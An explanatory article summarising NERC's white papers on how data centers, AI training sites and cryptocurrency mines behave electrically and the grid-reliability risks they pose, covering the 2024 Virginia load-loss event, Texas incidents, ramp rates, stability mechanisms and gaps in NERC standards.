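# NERC's white papers on the behavior and grid risks of data centers and other large computational loads

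## What are the NERC white papers, and what do they conclude?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit organization that writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid of the United States mainland and has further responsibilities in Canada and the northern part of Baja California, Mexico. In NERC's white paper *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* (July 2025), a task force drawn mainly from the power industry described how data centers, cryptocurrency mines and other very large electricity users behave and how they could affect the grid. A companion paper, NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (March 2026), examines whether the existing rules are adequate. NERC had planned to publish both papers in 2025.

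Both papers are advisory, so neither requires a utility or a data center to do anything. A NERC rule becomes binding through a longer process. Regulators' staff can still cite the papers, as Eubanks (2025) did in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, when she attached the whole first paper to her evidence in a Missouri case on electric service for large customers.

### How a NERC standard becomes binding

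In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress called for an "Electric Reliability Organization" to develop and enforce mandatory standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission, gave NERC that role in 2006, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*. NERC drafts each standard with the industry in an open process and submits it to FERC, which may approve it or direct changes. Compliance is mandatory once FERC approves a standard, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*.

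The *Electric reliability* section of the U.S. Code limits this power to the bulk power system, which covers the transmission network and the generation that keeps it reliable, but not local distribution lines. NERC's standards apply to "registered entities", the organizations on its registry, such as transmission owners, power plant operators and regional grid operators. Most data centers are not on the registry, so the standards don't apply to them directly.

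### Why a sudden drop in demand matters

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must produce as much power as customers draw at every moment. Within each interconnection (one of North America's separately synchronized grids), the generators turn in step to produce alternating current at a frequency of 60 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency rises when customers suddenly draw less power, because the generators speed up, and falls when customers draw more. Operators hold some generating capacity in reserve to correct these imbalances between supply and demand.

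Voltage, loosely the electrical pressure that drives current, depends much more on local conditions. A fault is a short circuit, such as when a tree touches a line. Voltage falls to zero at the fault and sags in the surrounding area until protective equipment disconnects the damaged section, usually within a fraction of a second. In slides for NERC's *Large Loads Task Force (LLTF) Kickoff Meeting* (2024), Agee Springer of ERCOT, which operates the grid that serves most of Texas, pointed out that generators must stay connected through such a sag, a duty known as ride-through, but no equivalent rule covered loads. In one Texas disturbance, loads of several types cut their consumption when voltage dipped in one area. Frequency across the whole interconnection rose to 60.235 hertz and took more than ten minutes to return to normal.

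### The task force and its authors

NERC approved the scope of the Large Loads Task Force in August 2024 and placed the task force under its Reliability and Security Technical Committee. NERC's *Large Loads Task Force (LLTF) Work Plan* lists Matthew Veith of the utility American Electric Power as chair, Springer as vice-chair, and Jack Gibfried and Evan Mickelson as the NERC staff leads.

The presentations at the first meeting, on October 8, 2024, give a fair idea of what worried grid operators. David Ball, a senior vice president at American Electric Power, warned that clusters of data centers could raise and lower their demand in a rhythm, and that parts of the grid could begin to separate before operators found the source. Springer reported that in the twelve months to February 2024, Texas had 255 five-minute intervals in which large loads changed their consumption by more than all the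 "regulation" reserve ERCOT had bought for that interval. Other changes on the grid can offset a swing in load, so the reserve did not necessarily run out each time, but the margin had clearly become thin.

Under the original work plan, both white papers were due by mid-2025 and a guideline on remedies a year later. In February 2025 NERC's board told its staff to write a wider action plan, according to NERC's *Large Loads Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The task force revised its first draft in response to more than 400 comments and scheduled a vote on it for June 18, according to the notice for NERC's *Large Loads Task Force (LLTF) Technical Workshop and Meeting* (2025). The gap paper's deadline slipped to the end of 2025, and the paper missed that date too. In December 2025 the parent committee made the task force a standing Large Loads Working Group, and the gap paper came out under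 the new group's name. The voluntary guideline came out in early May 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*.

The 2025 white paper has 40 listed contributors. Eight work for grid operators (ERCOT, PJM, the Southwest Power Pool and Ontario's Independent Electricity System Operator), eight for utilities and public power agencies such as Duke Energy, Southern Company and the Bonneville Power Administration, and seven for NERC. About as many work for consulting firms. Most of the rest came from research bodies, including the Electric Power Research Institute and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and one each came from a power generation company, a backup-power supplier and the firm that provided high-speed measurements of an AI data center. NERC thanked data-center developers and operators for their contributions, but none are on the list. Microsoft is the only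 data-center company among the contributors to the gap paper. The papers therefore largely reflect the grid industry's perspective, which matters where they rely on judgment.

### What counts as a large load

The task force defined a large load as a commercial or industrial facility, or several at a single site, that can pose reliability risks to the bulk power system because of its demand, operating characteristics or other factors. Examples include data centers, cryptocurrency mines, hydrogen electrolyzers, factories and arc furnaces. The definition has no minimum size in megawatts (MW).

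Several possible thresholds for a "large" load were available. In an informal survey that a subgroup ran in November 2024, most respondents defined "large" as above 50 MW, and the most common suggestion was 75 MW. ERCOT already uses 75 MW because a bigger site will probably need a transmission upgrade. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Virginia's concentration of data centers, uses 100 MW because it requires a more elaborate substation layout at that size. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, uses 1 MW, which comes from its tariffs. These thresholds are based on grid equipment and billing, and they give little indication of how a site will behave during a disturbance.

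The task force had several reasons for holding back. A 20 MW site is large on a distribution line and small on a transmission line. The same loss of demand also matters more in Texas than in the much bigger Eastern Interconnection, and even within Texas the limits on voltage differ from zone to zone. A fixed number would invite developers to build just beneath it. Above all, two sites with equal peak demand can behave quite differently. The task force named seven further characteristics that affect reliability:

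- how quickly the site connects
- its demand profile
- how predictable it is
- its ramp rate, or how fast its demand rises and falls
- its use of power electronics
- its sensitivity to voltage
- whether operators can switch it off in segments

The argument against relying on peak demand alone is sound, but a definition based on consequences suits a research program better than a binding rule, because owners need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. The task force expected to modify its wording for such uses. The working group kept the definition unchanged in the gap paper and recommended work on a formal entry for NERC's glossary. Size still matters, since the group also observed that several 100 MW loads may have less impact than one 500 MW load.

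### The 2025 ranking and recommendations

The 2025 white paper sorts 17 risks into three classes, with six rated high priority. Two of the six are resource adequacy (having enough generation to meet demand) and balancing and reserves (having enough standby capacity to correct short-term mismatches). The other four concern stability: ride-through, voltage stability, angular stability (the ability of generators to stay in step with one another), and oscillations (repeated swings in power and voltage). For ride-through, the task force could cite the loss of about 1,500 MW of demand, mainly from data centers, in Virginia in July 2024.

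Eight risks are medium priority: short-term demand forecasting, long-term demand forecasting, poor real-time coordination between sites and grid operators, transmission adequacy, frequency stability, cyber security, manual load shedding, and automatic under-frequency load shedding. Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the system. Operators order the manual kind, while the automatic kind starts when frequency falls too far.

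The lowest-ranked risks are harmonics (distortions of the smooth alternating wave), voltage fluctuations that make lights flicker, and system restoration after a blackout. The ranking applies to the bulk power system, and a local utility may rank these risks differently. In the Missouri case, another witness wanted large customers to report harmonic distortion. Eubanks shared the concern but noted that harmonics ranked low.

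The task force cited NERC's *Framework to Address Known and Emerging Reliability and Security Risks* (2021) for its method. The framework calls for analyzing each risk's exposure, scope, duration, impact and likelihood, but its passage on prioritization relies on technical expertise and does not weight these five criteria. The task force published its three lists without scores, so readers cannot tell whether angular stability, for example, is in the top class because of the risk's likelihood or its severity.

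Its six recommendations are assignments for NERC's own committees. The task force gave itself the first three, which are to identify gaps in existing processes and standards, identify remedies, and define each characteristic of large loads and classify the loads by those characteristics. It asked NERC's load modeling group to create and approve simulation models for each category of load, the protection group to assess effects on the equipment that detects and clears faults, and two assessment groups to find ways to assess the risk to resource adequacy.

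### The gap paper's verdict and its new ratings

The first of those assignments produced the gap paper, which concludes that existing reliability standards and the processes for planning, operating and securing the grid are "inadequate to address the risks posed by emerging large loads". According to the working group, this is because regulators built the system when most big customers had different operating characteristics. The group added that some utilities had begun closing the gaps while it was writing, so some findings may already be out of date.

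In Chapter 8 the working group replaced the single ranking with separate ratings for likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that a type of event causes a measurable harm to reliability. Impact is how bad that harm would be. The forced outage of one generator counts as low impact, and the sudden loss of several dozen transmission lines counts as high. The group then judged whether organizations already on NERC's registry could adequately manage the risk, chiefly through the conditions that transmission owners set for connection. It doubted that these conditions are enough for the most serious risks, because they vary between utilities and because utilities generally cannot impose financial penalties for poor performance.

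| Risk | 2025 priority | 2026 likelihood | 2026 impact | Manageable by existing registered entities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource adequacy | High | High | High | Yes |
| Transmission adequacy | Medium | High | High | No |
| Long-term demand forecasting | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Short-term demand forecasting | Medium | High | High | No |
| Balancing and reserves | High | High | High | No |
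| Real-time coordination (2026: also near-term planning) | Medium | High | High | No |
| Integration and operational readiness | Not listed | High | High | No |
| Frequency stability, Eastern and Western | Medium (one entry for all) | Low | High | No |
| Frequency stability, Texas | Medium (same entry) | High | High | No |
| Frequency stability, Québec | Medium (same entry) | Low | High | Yes |
| Voltage stability | High | High | High | No |
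| Angular stability | High | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Oscillations | High | Moderate | High | No |
| Ride-through (2026: lack of visibility of it) | High | High | High | Yes |
| Cyber security of the load | Medium | Moderate | High | No |
| Cyber security of its links to utilities | Not listed separately | Low | Low | Yes |
| Physical security | Not listed | Moderate | Moderate or high | No |
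| Manual load shedding | Medium | Moderate | High | Yes |
| Automatic load shedding | Medium | Low | High | Yes |
| Harmonics | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
| Voltage fluctuations | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
| System restoration | Low | Low | Low | Yes |

The two scales do not correspond exactly, but several risks clearly moved. Transmission adequacy, both kinds of forecasting and real-time coordination were medium in 2025 and now rate high on both measures. Angular stability fell to moderate on both. Its consequences range from the loss of a single plant to the separation of a large region, so the group chose a middle value. Chapter 8 does not explain the differences from the earlier ranking.

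Treating frequency stability separately for each interconnection is probably the most useful refinement. The Eastern and Western grids have a lot of inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, and have withstood their largest losses of load. The Texas grid is smaller, and many large loads are connecting in areas where it is already weak, so one fault can depress voltage across a wide area and trip many sites at once. Québec has abundant hydropower and normally keeps 1,000 MW of regulating margin in each direction, while its largest data center draws roughly 30 MW.

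These judgments are expert opinions, and the working group noted that it based the likelihood ratings on its contributors' experience, not on calculated probabilities. The ratings still matter because, under the 2021 framework, a severe risk warrants a mandatory standard even if it is unlikely. The group recommended pursuing standards for every risk rated high on either scale or moderate on both. All but four of the 22 entries meet that threshold, so the ratings do little to show what NERC should address first. The exceptions are harmonics, voltage fluctuations, system restoration and the security of communications with utilities. The third judgment is more selective. The group concluded that existing registered entities could not adequately manage 12 of the risks, so it recommended that NERC extend its registry.

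## How do data centers and cryptocurrency mines behave differently from ordinary loads?

A city's electricity demand comes from many thousands of motors, heaters, lights and other small loads. They switch on at different moments and respond differently to a dip in voltage, so the total usually changes gradually. Some load has always dropped off after a fault, but this variety kept the effect small, as Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues explained in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (2026). A data center or cryptocurrency mine concentrates up to hundreds of megawatts of similar equipment at one site. Most of it is power electronic load, which draws power through fast, software-controlled converters, so thousands of machines can change their consumption together in a fraction of a second.

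### From the transmission line to the chips

In *Large Loads* (2026), Meier, Wright and colleagues traced the path of electricity through a typical data center. Transformers lower the voltage to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts for distribution around the site, and then to about 400 volts for the server racks. Power supplies in the racks convert this alternating current to direct current at about 54 volts.

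In most conventional data centers, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the transformers and the racks. In the most common design, a rectifier turns alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back into clean alternating current for the servers. A battery connects to the direct-current link between the two, so it can take over without interruption.

The servers need constant power, and power is voltage times current, so the rectifier must draw twice the current when the grid voltage halves. If it reaches its current limit, it shuts down and the battery carries the load. Schneider Electric, a UPS manufacturer, gave the thresholds for one of its product ranges at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). Above 0.85 per unit (85% of normal voltage), the UPS takes all its power from the grid. Below that, it stays on the grid only while its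 current remains under the limit, and at 0.63 per unit a given load needs about 1.6 times the normal current. A lightly loaded UPS can therefore stay on the grid through a deeper dip than a fully loaded one. Below a floor of 0.5 or 0.63 per unit, depending on the model, the UPS always switches to battery. It returns to the grid after one second of stable voltage, and by default brings the load back over ten seconds. Much of this behavior is set in software, and new firmware allows the same products to share the load between grid and battery during moderate dips.

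UPS batteries typically last one or two minutes at the largest data centers, five minutes at cloud and shared sites, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites with financial customers, according to Meier and colleagues. If the grid has not recovered by then, backup generators take over. These usually have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes once they start, so the site cannot return to the grid immediately. Some sites use a rotary UPS, in which a flywheel supplies power until a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to transfer the load back by hand, according to NERC's January 2025 incident review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. In all these cases, grid operators see the demand disappear even though people using the servers notice nothing.

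Electronic drives control the speed of most cooling fans and pumps, and their voltage limits can differ from those of the computers. If the cooling stops and there is no spare system, the computers must shut down too. According to Meier and colleagues, cooling uses at most 30% to 40% of a site's electricity. They also cited an average ratio of total energy to computing energy of 1.56 for the industry and 1.09 for Google's sites, so computers use about 64% of the energy at an average site and 92% at Google's.

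Most of the computing and power equipment follows the Information Technology Industry Council's voltage-tolerance curve (the ITIC curve). Equipment that meets it can survive a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, but transmission faults often last three or four cycles of alternating current, or 50 to 67 milliseconds. The curve is meant to protect the equipment and the work it is doing, not to keep load on the grid.

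### Four types of site

The table combines descriptions from the 2025 white paper and from Meier and colleagues. Individual sites vary, and some mix several kinds of work.

| | Traditional data center | AI training site | AI inference site | Cryptocurrency mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Online services and storage | Creating and adjusting AI models | Running finished models for users | Solving puzzles to earn coins |
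| Main chips | General-purpose processors | Graphics processors (GPUs) or similar | GPUs or similar | Chips made only for mining |
| UPS for the computers | Usually | Often not | Varies | Usually not |
| Backup generators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Normal demand | Fairly steady | Rapid, repeated swings | Moderately variable | Steady unless prices rise |

Continuous service is the top priority at traditional data centers. The most redundant class has uptime above 99.995%, or less than about 26 minutes of interruption a year. Many traditional data centers are smaller than 30 MW. In Texas, ERCOT found that demand at cloud computing sites roughly follows demand across the whole grid, while demand at storage sites is flatter.

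An AI training site can tolerate interruptions because it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. After a power failure, the operator restarts from the last checkpoint and loses only the work since then. A UPS for all the GPUs would cost more than that lost work is worth, though the storage that holds the checkpoints still needs one. Without a UPS, the GPUs' power supplies typically disconnect when voltage falls outside the ITIC curve. The task force attributed this account to unnamed industry experts, so it is unclear what share of training sites work this way.

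Sources differ on whether inference causes rapid swings in demand. The 2025 white paper reports that current inference methods do not produce the rapid ramps seen in AI training. A year later, Meier and colleagues warned that bursts of requests could cause demand to fall by 80% to 90% in under a second. Their supporting chart shows only the power use of GPUs. Many of these swings should cancel out across a site that serves many unrelated requests, so the chart does not establish that a whole site's demand would fall this sharply.

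Cryptocurrency miners have thin margins, so they rarely install a UPS or generators. They run at a steady level while mining is profitable and stop when electricity costs more than the coins are worth. Most can also cut demand on request, some by as much as 95%.

### The Virginia event of July 10, 2024

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in Northern Virginia. An arrestor normally diverts lightning surges to the ground, but this one's failure caused a permanent short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, as it should.

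Many faults on overhead lines disappear once the power is off, so utilities program lines to reconnect automatically. This line was set to try three times at each end. The first attempt happened at both ends at the same time, and the other four happened separately. Because the fault was permanent, each attempt caused another fault, making six in 82 seconds, including the original. According to NERC, each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and lowered voltage in the area to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit.

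A static UPS would normally have carried the computers through each dip and then returned them to the grid. But many of the data centers had controls that counted the dips. Typically, a third dip within one minute switched the site to backup power (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*), where it stayed until staff reconnected it manually. The second and third dips came half a second and about 16 seconds after the first. At the third, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours. The total reduction was about 1,500 MW, all of it at data centers.

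The customers' own controls moved the load off the grid. No utility breaker opened at the data centers, and the utility's protection worked as designed. NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between automatic reconnection and the counting scheme. Each is sensible on its own, since automatic reconnection restores a line quickly and the counting scheme protects a data center from an unreliable supply.

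The loss was also spread across about 60 data center connections at 25 to 30 substations, by Bauer's count, and the loss at each ranged from 2 MW to 85 MW. None of these losses would have been remarkable on its own for a grid as large as the Eastern Interconnection, but the total was large because so many sites responded to the same dips in the same way.

Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, according to the incident review. The 2025 white paper gives the peak as 60.053 Hz, but the difference is too small to matter. Voltage reached 1.07 per unit. Katelynn Vance of Dominion Energy told NERC's conference that operators saw voltage rise by 10 kilovolts and switched off nine capacitor banks, which raise voltage, within seven minutes. The load took more than three hours to return. Its reconnection caused no significant problems, but NERC warned that an uncontrolled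 return could.

Vance reported several further events in the area, each of which transferred between 500 MW and 1,700 MW to backup. The second also took more than three hours to reverse, but in later events most of the load returned within about 15 minutes. Some data centers rode through without transferring any load, regardless of their distance from the fault, and some sites owned by the same company responded differently to similar dips. Distance and ownership are therefore poor predictors of how a site will react. Dominion found that it could not determine how an individual site behaved without high-resolution measurements at the site's connection. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that a fault in the same region moved roughly 3,000 MW to backup in July 2026.

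### Load losses in Texas

The Texas disturbance that pushed frequency to 60.235 Hz was about the same size as the Virginia event, but it is weaker evidence about computing loads. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events* (Gravois, 2024) reports that a breaker failed in December 2022 and one fault lasted 19 cycles, or about a third of a second. Hundreds of customers together cut about 1,560 MW. Oil and gas facilities accounted for the largest share, about 420 MW. Ten sites that had gone through ERCOT's connection process for large loads contributed only about 162 MW, and as far as ERCOT knew, all ten were cryptocurrency mines.

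Later events in Texas point more clearly to the mines. ERCOT searched its records from November 2023 and found 19 events at three clusters of mines, most of them after faults that cleared in the normal three or four cycles. On April 6, 2024, four neighboring mines experienced the same voltage dip, to an average of about 0.80 per unit across the three phases. Three lost all their load, and the fourth lost 24%. Gravois noted that voltage on the faulted phase had probably fallen much further, to around 0.5 per unit.

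Some of these losses may be partial because each mining machine runs on a single phase, so a fault on one phase can trip some machines and leave others running. In central Texas, faults on all three phases caused larger losses than faults on one.

NERC's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* (2026) examines the Texas record in more detail. Wharton (2026), summarizing that record for the grid operator PJM in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews*, reported that mines lost between 17% and 95% of their consumption in 26 events, that voltage dips to about 0.7 per unit were enough to trigger the losses, and that mines departed from the usual ITIC assumptions. A laboratory test of one common Bitcoin miner, cited by Meier and colleagues, partly supports this last finding. The machine ran continuously at 66% of its rated voltage, but survived a complete loss of voltage for only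 9.5 milliseconds, less than half the time on the ITIC curve. Meier and colleagues still recommend the curve as a stand-in when engineers lack better data, but it probably overstates what some mines can withstand.

### How fast demand changes

Large sites can also change their consumption quickly when nothing is wrong on the grid. The 2025 white paper includes a recording of a North American data center that dropped from about 450 MW to about 40 MW in 36 seconds, or about 11 MW per second. The site then stayed at around 7 MW for four hours before climbing back to 450 MW over a few minutes. The task force presented this as normal operation.

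A second recording shows a cryptocurrency mine shedding 298 MW in 25 seconds, or 11.9 MW per second. An operator had told the mine to reduce demand after an off-site telecommunications failure upset its controls and its power swung by about 25 MW. The recording shows how fast a mine can ramp down, but not how often mines do so unprompted. Meier and colleagues found that mines take from 20 seconds to 20 minutes to move most of their load up or down.

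Either ramp, if it continued for a minute, would amount to about 700 MW. Conventional generators cannot change their output nearly as fast.

### Why AI training makes power swing

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, over many repeated steps. Large groups of GPUs work on each step together, drawing high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results over the network. Because the software keeps the GPUs synchronized, their power swings add up instead of canceling out.

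According to Meier and colleagues, demand rises in each cycle as the model makes predictions from the training data, and falls while the software measures the errors. It rises again as the GPUs work out how each weight contributed to those errors, and falls as they update the weights. Shamseldein and colleagues report that these fluctuations can repeat from less than once a second to tens of times a second. Google has described the same alternation between computing and networking in its own machines.

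Saving a checkpoint interrupts this rhythm, and the change from training to saving can take less than a second. Breakdowns cause bigger interruptions because a training run needs all its machines, so one failure can stop the whole run and remove 30% to 50% of the active load. The software then reconfigures and restarts the job, which can happen tens of times a day. If several data centers share a job, a halt at one can make the others pause too.

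A single GPU's power use can jump within microseconds. Capacitors and controls in the power supplies spread that jump over as much as 50 milliseconds, or three cycles of alternating current, which is still extremely fast for the grid.

The most detailed measurement in the 2025 white paper comes from EdgeTunePower, which placed a high-speed recorder on a 50 MW block of a 200 MW training site. At its fastest, demand changed at 1.9 per unit per second for about 250 milliseconds. The task force did not state which rating it used as the base, but the arithmetic rules out the full site:

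- With a base of 50 MW, the rate is 1.9 × 50 = 95 MW per second. Over a quarter of a second, demand changes by about 24 MW, or nearly half the block.
- With a base of 200 MW, the rate is 380 MW per second and the change is 95 MW, which is almost twice the size of the block.

The base is therefore almost certainly 50 MW. The resulting rate is about eight times that of the ramp at the 450 MW data center, although the change lasted only a moment and involved far less power. If all four quarters of the site changed load together, the total change would be about 95 MW, but a recording of one block cannot show whether they do.

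At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, the world's largest AI training cluster when the task force wrote, demand can change by 35 to 70 MW or more within a minute as training starts and stops. This is an average of at least 0.6 to 1.2 MW per second. The figures do not show how much of the change happens in the first second, so they are less informative about fast swings than the EdgeTunePower recording. The task force thought a change of this size might be harmless at one site but could cause problems if demand at several sites changed together.

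More recent publications add some detail. Shamseldein and colleagues report that power swings during training range from tens of megawatts to more than 100 MW, but they took this range from the 2025 white paper. Meier and colleagues compared racks from two generations of GPUs and found much larger power variations with the newer one. They used an artificial test pattern, so their results indicate the relative size of the swings but not how they would look in a real training run.

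Meier and colleagues also reported a different kind of swing, from the power equipment itself. A data center owner ran its servers at full load and then idled them all together. At high load, a group of 40 UPS units began to oscillate. Disconnecting one pair of units stopped the oscillation, and the owner later fixed the problem by adjusting the rectifier controls. In one instance, the oscillation began after the utility removed one of the two transformers feeding the site, which changed the electrical conditions at the UPS inputs. The owner saw these oscillations only on its own side of the grid connection.

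## How could this behavior destabilize the grid, and why do planning models miss it?

A grid is stable if it returns to normal operation after a disturbance. Engineers check this in simulations before they connect a large new site. The 2025 white paper explains that mass disconnections of data centers attracted much attention partly because no study had predicted them, which suggests that other problems could also be going unnoticed.

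### Frequency

A sudden loss of load leaves surplus generation, which raises frequency. Two events of similar size show how much the rise depends on the grid:

- In the Eastern Interconnection, the loss of 1,500 MW in July 2024 raised frequency by 0.053 Hz. That is 1,500 ÷ 0.053, or about 28,000 MW per hertz.
- In Texas, the loss of about 1,560 MW in December 2022 raised frequency by 0.235 Hz. That is 1,560 ÷ 0.235, or about 6,600 MW per hertz.

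Each megawatt lost in Texas therefore moved frequency about four times as far. The comparison is rough, partly because two power plants with a combined output of 112 MW also tripped during the Texas event, so the real surplus was smaller (Conto, 2025, *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs*). The event also happened at 3:50 a.m., and a grid's sensitivity varies by hour as different generators run. According to the gap paper, Texas is most exposed when demand is low and wind and solar output is also low. Low demand means there is less spinning mass, and wind and solar plants that are producing little have little output to cut.

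ERCOT's limit for a sudden loss of load is 3,200 MW, which would raise frequency by roughly 0.48 Hz at the Texas ratio above. Grid Monitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025) gives a lower figure of 2,600 MW. In a notice to market participants, ERCOT (2026) reported that four groups of large loads could cause losses above 3,200 MW, mainly because computational loads could not ride through voltage dips well enough. Cheng's *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) places two of the groups in North and North Central Texas.

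A year earlier, ERCOT had modeled 3,055 MW of large electronic loads in West Texas alone, according to its *FAQ* (2025). That was the full approved capacity of the sites already operating, so the load they could lose at any moment was probably smaller.

When generators spin too fast, protective equipment disconnects them, which brings frequency down. But according to the 2025 white paper, the disconnections can also overload lines, disturb voltage, or remove so much generation that frequency then falls too low. Each of these problems can trigger more protective equipment and spread the outage.

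### Generator synchronism

Generators must also stay in step with one another. The power that a generator sends across a line is roughly

P = (E × V ÷ X) × sin δ

where E is the generator's internal voltage, V is the voltage at the far end, X is the line's opposition to alternating current, and δ is the angle by which the generator runs ahead of the far end. Power is greatest at 90 degrees. Well past that point, the generator delivers less power as the angle grows, so it accelerates further and falls out of step. Protection must then disconnect it before it suffers serious damage.

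A nearby fault pushes the voltage V toward zero, so the generator can deliver little power. Its turbine keeps driving it, so the angle grows. Once protective equipment clears the fault, customers draw power again, and this demand slows the generator. If a data center switched to its batteries during the fault, much of that demand is missing. The 2025 white paper includes a simulation in which a large load trips and several generators lose synchronism within seconds.

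Kundu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar chain of events in more detail in *Managing Risks from Large Digital Loads Using Coordinated Grid-Forming Storage Network*. They added five AI data centers to a standard test network and applied a 200-millisecond fault. The network stayed stable without the data centers, but when they were included, four of the five disconnected within 1.3 seconds, and three large generators tripped about four seconds after the fault began. The network lost 6.8 gigawatts (GW) of generation, and automatic load shedding cut off 5.4 GW of demand.

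With batteries at the data centers, only two of the centers disconnected, but the same three generators still tripped. Spreading the same battery capacity across 57% of the network's load connections, with coordinated controls, kept all the generators running even though three data centers disconnected. These results demonstrate the mechanism but give little indication of how likely it is on a real grid, because Kundu and colleagues used very simple models of the data centers and a fault that lasted at least three times as long as a normal transmission fault.

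The equation also helps explain two less obvious risks in the 2025 white paper. When a local load disappears, nearby generators send their power to customers farther away, which raises X and lowers the limit on how much they can safely deliver. Data-center electronics can also raise local voltage, and generators compensate by lowering E. They then need a larger angle to deliver the same power, which leaves less margin. Power plants built beside data centers to avoid transmission upgrades are especially exposed, because they connect to the rest of the grid through the weak lines that would otherwise have been upgraded.

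A fault on one phase of a line doesn't usually threaten nearby generators, but the gap paper notes that it could if it causes a large data center to disconnect.

### Voltage

Alternating-current equipment exchanges reactive power with the grid. This power does no useful work, but too little of it lowers voltage and too much raises voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, so when a large load suddenly disconnects, they absorb less. The capacitor banks that supported the load keep producing it, and voltage rises. In Virginia in July 2024, two automatic voltage regulators near the data centers each absorbed about 120 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, as Vance told NERC's conference, and operators still had to switch off capacitors. If voltage rises too far, other loads and generators can trip as well.

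A data center that stays connected and keeps drawing full power during a deep voltage dip needs more current, which pulls voltage down further. The gap paper warns that ride-through rules could help frequency and synchronism but increase the reactive support needed to prevent voltage collapse. Shamseldein and colleagues argue that temporarily reducing load during a severe dip can help the grid, as long as the load returns promptly and predictably.

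### Balancing and its standards

Balancing authorities match supply and demand in each part of an interconnection. They track the area control error, which is the difference between actual and scheduled power exchanges with neighboring areas, adjusted for frequency. A control system continually adjusts selected generators to bring the error back toward zero.

Balancing generation with demand works well when demand changes gradually. A data center that changes its demand by 11 MW per second can use up the available reserves before slower generators respond, especially if demand at other sites moves in the same direction. A sudden loss of data center demand also leaves operators unsure when it will return. If they reduce generation to match the lower demand and the data centers then return without warning, frequency falls.

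The gap paper finds weaknesses in three of NERC's balancing standards:

- **BAL-001** limits how long the area control error can stay outside its bounds. A violation requires more than 30 consecutive minutes, so a severe but short swing can comply. A second measure covers 12 months, so good performance in one period can offset bad performance in another.
- **BAL-002** covers recovery from sudden imbalances. Its definition of these events centers on lost generation and does not explicitly include a large load that trips or ramps.
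- **BAL-003** sets how strongly each area must respond to changes in frequency. Balancing authorities report their largest credible loss of generation for this calculation, but not their largest credible loss of load.

The BAL-003 calculation uses the margin between normal frequency and the level at which automatic load shedding begins. It does not separately consider how far frequency can safely rise. That omission was reasonable when losses of load were much smaller and rarer than losses of generation. Better models and enforceable ride-through rules could reduce the need to rewrite all three standards, so the working group did not conclude that NERC must do so.

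### Oscillations

A grid has natural frequencies at which power tends to swing back and forth. A load that pulses at one of these frequencies can cause resonance, in which each pulse adds to the swing and a modest fluctuation becomes a large one. Shamseldein and colleagues describe three ranges:

- Below about 1 Hz, groups of generators in distant regions can swing against each other.
- From about 1 to 2.5 Hz, generators close together can swing against each other.
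- At 5 Hz and above, the long shafts that connect turbines to generators can twist back and forth.

In simulations, a load pulsing at 1 Hz caused a resonant response in a generator, while a 10 Hz pulse had a much weaker effect. A generator also absorbed more of the load's fluctuation on a weak grid than on a strong one.

The clearest example of a regional oscillation came from a steam turbine in Florida. In January 2019, according to the 2025 white paper, the turbine began producing a 200 MW swing at 0.25 Hz. This matched a natural frequency of the Eastern Interconnection, and swings of up to 50 MW appeared in New England. The swings lasted 18 minutes, with no reported damage or outages. A group of AI data centers whose power use rose and fell at the same frequency could in principle have the same effect, depending on their location and the size of their swings.

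The evidence on turbine shafts is also indirect, because the white paper uses calculations for two proposed arc furnaces, which melt steel with an electric arc. One furnace's fluctuations would match a natural frequency of a turbine shaft and produce continuous twisting forces, while the other's would miss the shaft's natural frequencies and have little lasting effect. Repeated stress can wear out a shaft even when no single swing breaks it, and a load that pulses every five seconds would cause more than 17,000 cycles a day. Shamseldein and colleagues consider sustained fluctuations a concern when they exceed 1% to 2% of a generator's rated power.

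Engineers have recorded smaller and more local oscillations at or near data centers and other large loads:

- **1 Hz:** In 2023, electronics at a data center disturbed the grid once a second. Each disturbance set off an 11 Hz vibration that died away quickly. The 2025 white paper places the site in the Midwest, although its source is a case study of Dominion, whose territory is centered on Virginia.
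- **14.7 Hz:** A voltage oscillation grew in a part of Dominion's network with many data centers, particularly after nearby hydroelectric plants reduced their output and left the grid weaker. The white paper attributes oscillations on this network to interactions between the input stages of UPS units.
- **23 Hz:** A large load in Texas caused power swings of about 37 MW, according to Shamseldein and colleagues, and they shrank considerably only when the site reduced its demand. Yazdanpanah (2025), of ERCOT, reported about 50 MW from peak to trough and offered only speculation about the cause.

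These cases show that data centers and other large loads can disturb the surrounding grid, but none involved a region-wide swing like Florida's or a damaged turbine. Power equipment caused at least the 1 Hz and 14.7 Hz cases, so those two are not evidence that the rhythm of AI training has caused such problems.

Utilities have no agreed way to judge when an oscillation becomes dangerous. The gap paper found no limits designed for reliability. Existing power-quality limits are much stricter than reliability requires, so exceeding them shows only that sensitive equipment nearby might have trouble.

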